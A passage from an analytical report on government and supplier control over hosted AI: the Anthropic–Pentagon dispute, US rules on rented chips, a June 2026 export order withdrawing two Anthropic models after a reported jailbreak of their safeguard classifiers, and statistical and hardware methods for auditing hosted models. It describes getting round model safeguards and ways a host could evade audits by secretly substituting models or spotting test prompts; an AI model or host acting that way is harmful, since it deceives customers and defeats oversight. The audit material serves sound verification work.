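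Both sides may have been right about different versions of Claude. If Ramasamy's description is accurate, Anthropic could not interfere with the copy the Pentagon was running. But Anthropic had already trained that copy, including its refusals, and would train the next one. The Pentagon could reject an update it distrusted and keep an older model, but it would then fall behind. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more broadly for the government that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter access is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This is true, but it applies equally to every developer that supplies the military with models.

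The Pentagon, as the customer, threatened to end the service. Duffy's paper *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider without disrupting operations. The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately, and Hegseth told Anthropic to continue the service for up to six months. He had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to compel the company to provide Claude without its restrictions. A foreign ministry that depended on Claude could not give Anthropic such orders.

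OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon that set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Duffy notes that OpenAI could enforce those limits only by ending the contract. A supplier in that position has to choose between tolerating a breach and cutting off an army, perhaps in wartime.

The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their military work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which listed the case as ongoing in November.

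### The American rule on rented chips

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a rule against this practice into effect on 19 November 2026.

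A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and 12 million corresponds to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's figure of about 750. For newer chips, the number is about 330, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

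WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this threshold low, noting that the cancelled diffusion rule of 2025 would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Running 750 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed would do about a tenth of the computation that the research institute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. BIS adds together "linked" data centres that share work, so a company could perhaps avoid the limit by renting from many unconnected centres. These would be much less useful for training one large model than for answering users' requests.

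The ownership test depends on where a company, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered. The restricted places are Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, but employing a Chinese engineer does not make a French company Chinese. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS looks beyond the direct customer. A European firm can trigger the requirement if it rents chips to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one.

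The rule is unclear about how to count access towards the threshold. WilmerHale describes BIS as adding up the access that all restricted companies receive at a centre, while Katten advises operators to track the total for each group of related customers. A centre with several small Chinese customers could exceed the threshold on WilmerHale's reading but not on Katten's.

Suppliers also need a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Suppliers don't need a licence if the recipient has its headquarters in America, but they must report these transactions every month.

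Data centres already serving restricted companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives 19 November as the start date of the rule, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), it is not clear what happens to a centre that applies in time but gets no answer.

To comply, a data centre needs to know:

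- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and who owns the customer directly or indirectly
- whether a customer resells computing power, or trains or provides models for a restricted company
- how much processing performance restricted companies receive across all its linked sites
- whether any of this has changed since the chips arrived
- whether a customer claiming the exemption for commercial recommendation systems uses the chips for nothing else.

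The centre has to share enough of this with its chip supplier. If it won't or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. An earlier rule, from January 2026, required exporters to check that customers selling AI as a service would not secretly transfer model weights or give prohibited parties remote access (Mayer Brown, 2026).

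The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. A bill to give BIS clearer authority over remote access passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but has not become law. BIS nevertheless maintains that a 2023 rule already covered much of this business, so it may consider some companies' old contracts illegal. Katten explains that BIS already required a licence if a restricted company used more than half of a centre's computing power. That requirement may be why Nvidia told operators in November that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

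This rule does not let Washington switch off a chip in Malaysia. According to WilmerHale, if a data centre there starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the new use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the current owner had nothing to do with importing the chips. The operator could ignore this and keep its machines running, but it would risk penalties and the loss of future American chips. Losing future chips would matter more to an operator that plans to expand than to one that already has enough.

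## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The Commerce Department tried a more direct way of controlling hosted AI five months before its rule on rented chips took effect. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two new models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were three days old. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

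### From release to restoration

| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement; Anthropic shuts both models down | None | None |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of trusted partners | None | Some US organisations |
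| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | None | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | General public | Some US organisations, with talks about adding others |

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick did not say why the requirement was necessary. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last until further notice, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

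American export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered a Canadian programmer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

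The second letter, on 26 June, let named organisations use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The exemption also covered the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. It did not apply to Fable 5.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, which is why sources give either date as the end of the restriction. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more American and foreign partners, so those foreign partners were still waiting for the model when the legal restriction ended.

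### Is answering a prompt an export?

The government normally changes export rules by publishing them, often after asking for comments. Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which skips that process and takes effect at once. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, including some by Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences.

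Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The order also barred the citizens and governments of allied countries, which makes the second ground an odd basis for it.

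Both grounds also require an export. Sending model weights abroad would move something across a border, but a user of Fable 5 receives only answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. In 2016 BIS said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Mayer Brown adds that in June 2026 BIS's website still carried three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, advising that using cloud software is not an export.

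The government could reply in two ways. The first is that access might eventually transfer much of what a model can do, because foreign developers can train their own models on the model's answers, as Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of doing. Harvard Law Review counters this by comparing models to ordinary programs. With a lot of work, an engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

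*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the other reply. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology. The user plainly receives the answer, so there is no question of whether anything was released. But this theory supports controlling certain answers, whereas Lutnick's letter named the models and did not say which controlled items they might help anyone make.

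Rozenshtein considered the legal basis at least plausible on its face, and Harvard Law Review called it "novel and uncertain". Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown also point to the bill on remote access that the House passed in January. The bill suggests that BIS lacked this power, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power BIS already had, though legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already claims.

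No court has settled the question. Legion, an American legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, saying it had "instantaneously" lost the tool central to its work, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It had dropped the case by 7 July, after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Anthropic never sued over the order. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiating may have been quicker than litigation, and 18 days is fast for a dispute of this kind. But negotiating left the government free to make the same legal claim again.

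### The reported flaw

David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest early account of the government's case. As Rozenshtein summarises it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way round Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the flaw was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and described the export control as a last resort.

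Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to do one kind of thing it should refuse. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in thousands of hours of trying, and that the reported method had exposed only a few minor, already known software weaknesses.

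In a later account, on 30 June, Anthropic conceded that in one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, even its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

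If these results are right, the order took almost nothing away from attackers, who could have done the same work with models that stayed on sale. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. It also said that researchers from the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", referring to a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether officials had found something that Anthropic's tests missed.

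A short pause can be reasonable even if the flaw later turns out to be minor. Officials had a report about a model with the same abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. They could not know within days whether a similar trick would unlock those abilities too.

The order's scope is harder to justify. If Anthropic had been able to separate foreign users from American ones, the order would not have stopped an American criminal from using the reported method. Export law let the department restrict only foreigners, which probably explains the order's scope better than the danger does. A way round Fable's safeguards also doesn't explain why Glasswing partners had to lose Mythos 5, which had few safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to organisations it trusted. Officials may have had a separate worry about the foreign partners or about foreign staff at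 American ones, but they did not mention one in the letter.

#### Was the stated reason a pretext?

The order came within days of the report about the flaw. That timing is consistent with the stated reason, but also with the theory that the administration wanted to hurt a company it was already fighting in court over military contracts. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell safety concerns from an attempt to crush a company the government disliked.

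Similar cases at first favoured the second theory. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. This did less damage than the order to Anthropic, because it was a request and the model was not yet on sale, but it suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

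The restriction also ended at roughly the same time as the stated reason for it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government then withdrew the controls. An administration that only wanted to punish Anthropic could easily have kept finding fault. Most likely, the concern was genuine and bad relations made officials quicker to use a drastic remedy. The internal records that could confirm this are not public.

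Anthropic's technical explanation for cutting off its American customers is convincing. Even a customer that Anthropic knew by name, such as an American bank, would have foreign employees, and the order barred them too. When the government wanted selected American organisations to have Mythos 5 again, it had to exempt their foreign staff explicitly. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown might also have served a political purpose, by making the order look as disruptive as possible.

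The reported concern was cyber misuse by people who got round the safeguards, and Lutnick's legal grounds concerned the intelligence services of rival states. Nobody in the government claimed that access to Fable 5 would give Canada or France a decisive advantage. The case is therefore poor evidence for or against the argument that suppliers should withhold capabilities to preserve a balance of power. It does show that a restriction aimed at criminals and rivals can also affect allies.

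### Reliability

Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 without notice three days after its release, so they did not get what they had been led to expect. But the company could not lawfully have kept serving its foreign customers, and it told everyone at once and restored the service the day after it was allowed to. The main doubt is whether, before the letter, Anthropic had refused to repair the flaw or withdraw the model voluntarily, as Sacks says. If so, it passed up a chance to give its customers a more orderly interruption. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it had not been shown a flaw that led to any harmful result.

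The model was also somewhat more restricted when it returned. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The government did worse. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government, and said that nothing in that section authorised a mandatory licence for releasing them. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models. A lawyer could defend this, because the department used an older statute, not the executive order. But a foreign company that had read the order would have wrongly concluded that the US government had decided against such licences.

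On 5 June, the administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security that told American agencies to make sure no company could disable or degrade an AI system their people depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that a week later the government made Anthropic disable Mythos for allied governments, some of which were using it to find weaknesses in critical systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

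A similar order in the future might be worse for foreign customers. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify users' nationality, it can obey such an order while continuing to serve Americans. In June, American businesses lost access too, so they had a reason to press for a quick settlement, and one of them filed the only lawsuit challenging the order. Foreign customers would have less help if only they were cut off.

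### Disclosure

An outsider trying to understand the restriction learned about it piece by piece, and mostly from the company and the press.

| Element | When it became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 12 June | Anthropic, and Axios the same day |
| Scope | 12 June in outline, 16 June in full | Anthropic, then Bloomberg |
| Legal authority | 16 June | Bloomberg |
| Reason | From 12 June, in competing versions | Anthropic and Sacks |
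| What would end it | Only as it was ending | Lutnick |

Anthropic did well by this measure. Within hours it announced the restriction, said whom it covered and gave its own understanding of the reason, noting that the letter contained no details. It did not publish the letter, so when Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, he had to infer the likely legal basis from the company's description.

The Commerce Department sent a private letter and declined to comment when Bloomberg obtained it. There can be good reason to withhold the technical details of an unrepaired security flaw, because announcing them might tell attackers where to look. But the department could have named the statute, or said what Anthropic had to do before the controls would end, without helping any attacker. The letter explained how to apply for a licence but not what would persuade the department to grant one.

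The announcement that ended the controls was public but brief. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach users the government wanted to keep them from. Fortune (2026) reports that he also spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That condition is vaguer and potentially much broader than repairing a flaw, and a foreign customer can't easily tell whether a model will keep meeting it.

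### Reactions at home and abroad

The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, the week after the cut-off. Lutnick and several heads of AI companies attended. Just Security expected dependence on American technology to be an underlying theme there. Emmanuel Macron of France, Mark Carney of Canada and Narendra Modi of India, a guest at the summit, were among the leaders who took up the issue. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

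One proposal was to give access to trusted partners. How much this would reassure allies depends on who chooses the partners and whether they can lose their status as suddenly as they gained it. The exemption of 26 June is not an encouraging model, because the American government drew up the list and Anthropic described the organisations that got Mythos 5 back as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

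Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling". The government was barring close allies from a model while loosening its controls on advanced chips for China, a rival. Others blamed Anthropic. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said Dario Amodei's warnings about AI had brought the order on the company. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but only after an assessment by outside experts and with protection against arbitrary decisions.

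The complaints in Washington were about procedure. A congressional letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), said his action appeared to be a significant new use of export controls that raised important questions for the rest of the industry. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

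Fears that Washington was using AI to coerce its allies may have been exaggerated. Lutnick made no demand of any foreign government in his letter, the shutdown affected Americans equally, and it ended in less than three weeks. But Retailleau's point still holds, because it concerns what the United States could do in a later dispute. A foreign ministry might have doubted before June that Washington could quickly withdraw a hosted model, but the shutdown showed that a letter to the developer would be enough, at least until a court decided otherwise.

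So far Washington has used that power mainly to influence developers. When asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the June executive order.

### New models since June

OpenAI cooperated before receiving a letter. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for general release, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). This disrupted customers much less than the Anthropic order did, since nobody yet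 depended on the model.

The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that a process is not really voluntary if companies have seen what may happen to those that displease the government. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects that a president could favour friendly companies and customers without anyone finding out. The evidence so far shows that OpenAI complied with a request, which it might have done even if the government had not acted against Anthropic. After 12 June, however, no developer could assume it was free to ignore such a request.

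Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that a classified test of cyber abilities determines which models the process covers. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, but the order gives no criteria for selecting them. A hospital in Spain that wants a new model to defend its network therefore can't find out whether it could qualify for early access.

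Officials had 60 days to write the detailed framework, and the White House said at the start of August that they had finished on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had been able to read the rules, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out.

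The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an ally could be subject to a restriction that its American supplier can read but the ally cannot.

The administration has since put more effort into a separate agreement, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four parts: internal controls on models, teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire the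 auditors by the end of the year. The four parts could make a dangerous flaw less likely to reach the public, but none promises foreign customers notice before a cut-off or limits the government's power to order one.

The government has also become less open about its own testing. CAISI, whose researchers examined Fable's safeguards in June, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the center has stopped publishing its research, and former officials say the White House has asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. If Washington withdraws another model because of a reported flaw, foreign customers will probably have to rely on the developer's account of how serious the flaw is.

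## How a buyer or supplier can verify restrictions

Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could not check for themselves how serious its flaw was. A buyer that doesn't want to take its supplier's word about whether a product has undisclosed limits will want to inspect the supplier's machines and software. The supplier will want to see how the buyer uses them, in case it is ignoring the conditions of the sale. Both have secrets that these checks could expose.

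### The F-35 and the rumoured kill switch

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter, and twenty countries have joined the programme. In March 2025, soon after Washington stopped sending Ukraine arms and intelligence, newspapers across Europe repeated an old rumour that the United States could disable other countries' F-35s with a remote "kill switch".

Official denials that the F-35 has a kill switch varied in strength. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, as saying there was "no indication that this is possible". The Swiss defence ministry said it was not possible, and that Switzerland needed nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said "there is no kill switch", according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. Breaking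 Defense (2025) reported that two American allies had by then said they were reconsidering their future fighters.

Vansina could report only what Belgium knew. Switzerland had ordered F-35s but had not yet received any, so its ministry presumably relied on what the supplier had told it. The Pentagon was in a position to know, but it would probably have denied having a kill switch even if one existed. A better reason to doubt the rumour is that an enemy who found the switch might be able to ground American F-35s too, and foreign customers who found it would have good reason to stop buying American aircraft. The defence site The War Zone (TWZ) found no evidence of a kill switch.

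TWZ argues that an F-35 fleet would soon become unusable without American support, so Washington wouldn't need a kill switch. Export rules require many of the boxes holding critical electronics to stay sealed, so operators must send them to approved facilities for repair. Maintaining the stealth coating requires special equipment. Spare parts are scarce even for the US Air Force, and an operator without American support would have to take them from some of its aircraft to keep the others flying.

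The F-35 also depends on a computer network, ALIS, which the United States is replacing with ODIN. Operators use it to order parts and to load mission data files, which describe enemy air defences and help the pilot follow the route where radar is least likely to detect the aircraft. An American unit prepares these files for foreign operators. The countries it serves, including Britain, Japan and Israel, pay all the unit's costs, but US policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. An F-35 with old mission data could still take off, but it would become easier to shoot down as the enemy moved or changed its radars.

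Some buyers have negotiated more access than others.

| Operator | Access | What it can probably check | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most countries | They fly the aircraft and do some maintenance | Performance in exercises; their own stock of parts | The sealed electronics and most of the software |
| United Kingdom | It also fits non-American weapons | Whether those weapons work with the aircraft | A reprogramming laboratory of its own, which the United States refused in 2009 |
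| Israel | It installs its own software, overhauls aircraft at home and can operate outside ALIS and ODIN | The parts it overhauls and the software it wrote | A guaranteed supply of foreign spare parts |

Lockheed Martin's *The F-35 Advantage* cites British assurances that the UK fleet operates independently. The UK may be able to decide on its own to fly a mission, but its fleet still needs American data and parts. No other operator has as much access as Israel, according to TWZ, and even Israel could not make the United States send parts. The Swiss ministry acknowledged that to be completely independent, Switzerland would have to develop the whole system itself, which the ministry considered unrealistic.

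Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence institute, thought the worry about mission data was too narrow. A country that also depends on the United States for targeting, long-range communications and munitions would have bigger problems than mission data if it were cut off. It would learn more by estimating how long each would last without American help than by searching for a kill switch.

Physical access doesn't guarantee that a buyer will find a hidden limit. Ukraine reportedly had HIMARS launchers that had been altered without the public's knowledge, and perhaps without Ukraine's. Most of Crypto AG's customers missed the weakness in cipher machines they owned. A customer of a hosted model has no physical access and sees only its own requests and the answers.

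### Testing a hosted model from outside

A customer can still compare those answers with answers from a model it trusts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The test is meant to detect changes that a host might make to save money or add a function. These include quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory; fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples; and watermarking, which biases word choice so that software can later recognise the text.

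The test works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. In the main experiments there were 25, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article.
2. It collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference model and the same number from the service.
3. It scores the similarity of each pair of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same piece of text.
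4. It adds the average similarity within the first set to the average within the second, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.
5. It shuffles the answers between the two sets many times to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

In simulations with known changes, mainly quantisation and watermarking, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent at 5 per cent significance. It detected a small loss of precision, from 32 to 16 bits per weight, much less often. It always detected a swap to an entirely different model, except when both models belonged to Meta's Llama family. For two pairs within that family, it detected the swap about three times in four.

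In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They used a stricter 1 per cent significance level, repeated each test ten times and failed a service if the test rejected it at least five times. Eleven of the 31 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One Llama service, from Perplexity, differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

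A failed test doesn't prove that a customer got worse answers, or that the host meant to deceive anyone. In coding tasks, services whose answers differed more in wording also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the two were only moderately related. A mistake in the host's settings could also cause a service to fail. Gao and colleagues disclose that one of them, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, and say they gave no provider the results before publication.

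The main difficulty for a foreign ministry is finding an original version of the model to compare with the one it is using. Meta published Llama's weights, so anyone with enough compute could run the original. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do that with their closed models. The ministry could compare this month's answers with last month's, or ask a friendly organisation in the United States to send the same prompts from its own account. The first comparison might reveal a change and the second might reveal unequal treatment, but neither would reveal a limit that had applied to every customer from the start.

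#### Work since 2024

Later work has examined hosts that try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantised models scored almost the same as the originals on standard benchmarks, so an auditor who looks only at scores may miss the substitution. A host can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model, or by recognising benchmark questions and sending them to the original. It can also keep secret its temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. An auditor who finds a difference may then be unable to tell whether the host substituted the model or just changed the setting.

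*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a more specialised test, which ranks answers from the service among answers from the reference model. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The paper evaluates the test on quantised, fine-tuned, jailbroken and fully replaced models, and compares it with two older tests on three major public services. According to the paper, fingerprinting, which identifies a model from patterns in its writing, fails to detect quantised copies.

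Buyers have particular reason to be suspicious of "shadow APIs", which claim to give access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined these services using a fingerprinting tool and the 2024 test. It applied the test to three providers and eight model configurations. At one provider, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. The paper cautions that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the answers the auditor sampled.

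*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents an audit for detecting hosts that substitute another model only some of the time. The audit allows for small changes in temperature, which should reduce false accusations. In experiments with a small Qwen model, it could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the 16-bit original, but success depended on the prompts, and the researchers found no general rule for predicting it. By 2026, therefore, a customer with a good reference had a fair chance of catching a crude substitution but could not rely on any of these tests to catch every change.

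### How many requests a test needs

Suppose a model normally completes 80 per cent of a ministry's tasks and the ministry wants to know if this has fallen to 70 per cent. It decides to accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real drop. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, so the number of tasks it needs in each sample is

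(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

The ministry needs about 290 tasks from before the suspected change and 290 from after it. Smaller drops require many more tasks, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 80 to 76 per cent, as in the earlier example of a host that secretly uses a weaker model for some requests, takes about 1,700 tasks in each sample. A ministry that runs such a test every week can also expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

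Looking at the answers themselves can take fewer requests than scoring them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives the number of requests as

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq),

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that an answer from the substitute gives it away, and δ is the risk of missing it that the auditor will accept. If one request in five goes to the substitute and a quarter of its answers give it away, εq is 0.05, and the auditor needs only about 60 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. This assumes that the auditor can recognise a telltale answer with confidence. If the genuine model sometimes produces similar answers, the auditor needs more.

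The same formula applies to a hidden limit that affects very few requests. Suppose a model refuses, or gives a deliberately poor answer, once in 10,000 random requests, and the customer always recognises this. The chance that none of n requests triggers the limit is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 30,000. At a cent per request the test would cost $300, so the host's cap on the number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

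#### Limits that appear only in wartime

After 30,000 clean requests, the ministry can be fairly confident that any limit affects fewer than one in 10,000 requests of the kind it sent. But the limit it fears most may never affect such requests. A host might block help with choosing targets only in a certain region, and only after an official changes a setting. Requests sent in peacetime would not trigger that limit, so even 30 million clean ones would not reveal it.

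A ministry can improve the test by running exercises that imitate a war, with realistic requests from the accounts its forces would use. This can reveal a restriction triggered by the requests, but not one triggered by a government order or the outbreak of war. A host that recognises the exercise could also behave well until it ends. Physical weapons present a similar problem. Ukraine could have fired its launchers every day with the rockets it had without discovering a lock that stopped them from firing missiles it had not received.

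The host may also not have written the rule yet, in which case no test can find it. For example, a company might decide on the first day of a war to restrict its service. To assess this risk, the customer has to look at the host's legal obligations and incentives instead.

### Attestation and proofs of inference

Statistical tests work without the host's help. A host that wants customers to trust it can offer stronger evidence. Attestation uses hardware to report what a machine is running. Nvidia describes the process in its Fleet Intelligence service, which monitors chips in data centres:

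1. Software on the server collects measurements from the chip, including the state of its firmware, the basic software that controls it.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a digital certificate that leads back to Nvidia, so that nobody else can forge them.
3. The server sends the signed measurements to an online checking service that Nvidia runs.
4. That service compares them with values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

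Passing the check shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered the firmware, but it doesn't identify the AI model on the chip. To identify the model, the host would also have to measure the server software and compute a hash of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if even one weight changes. The hardware would then sign these together.

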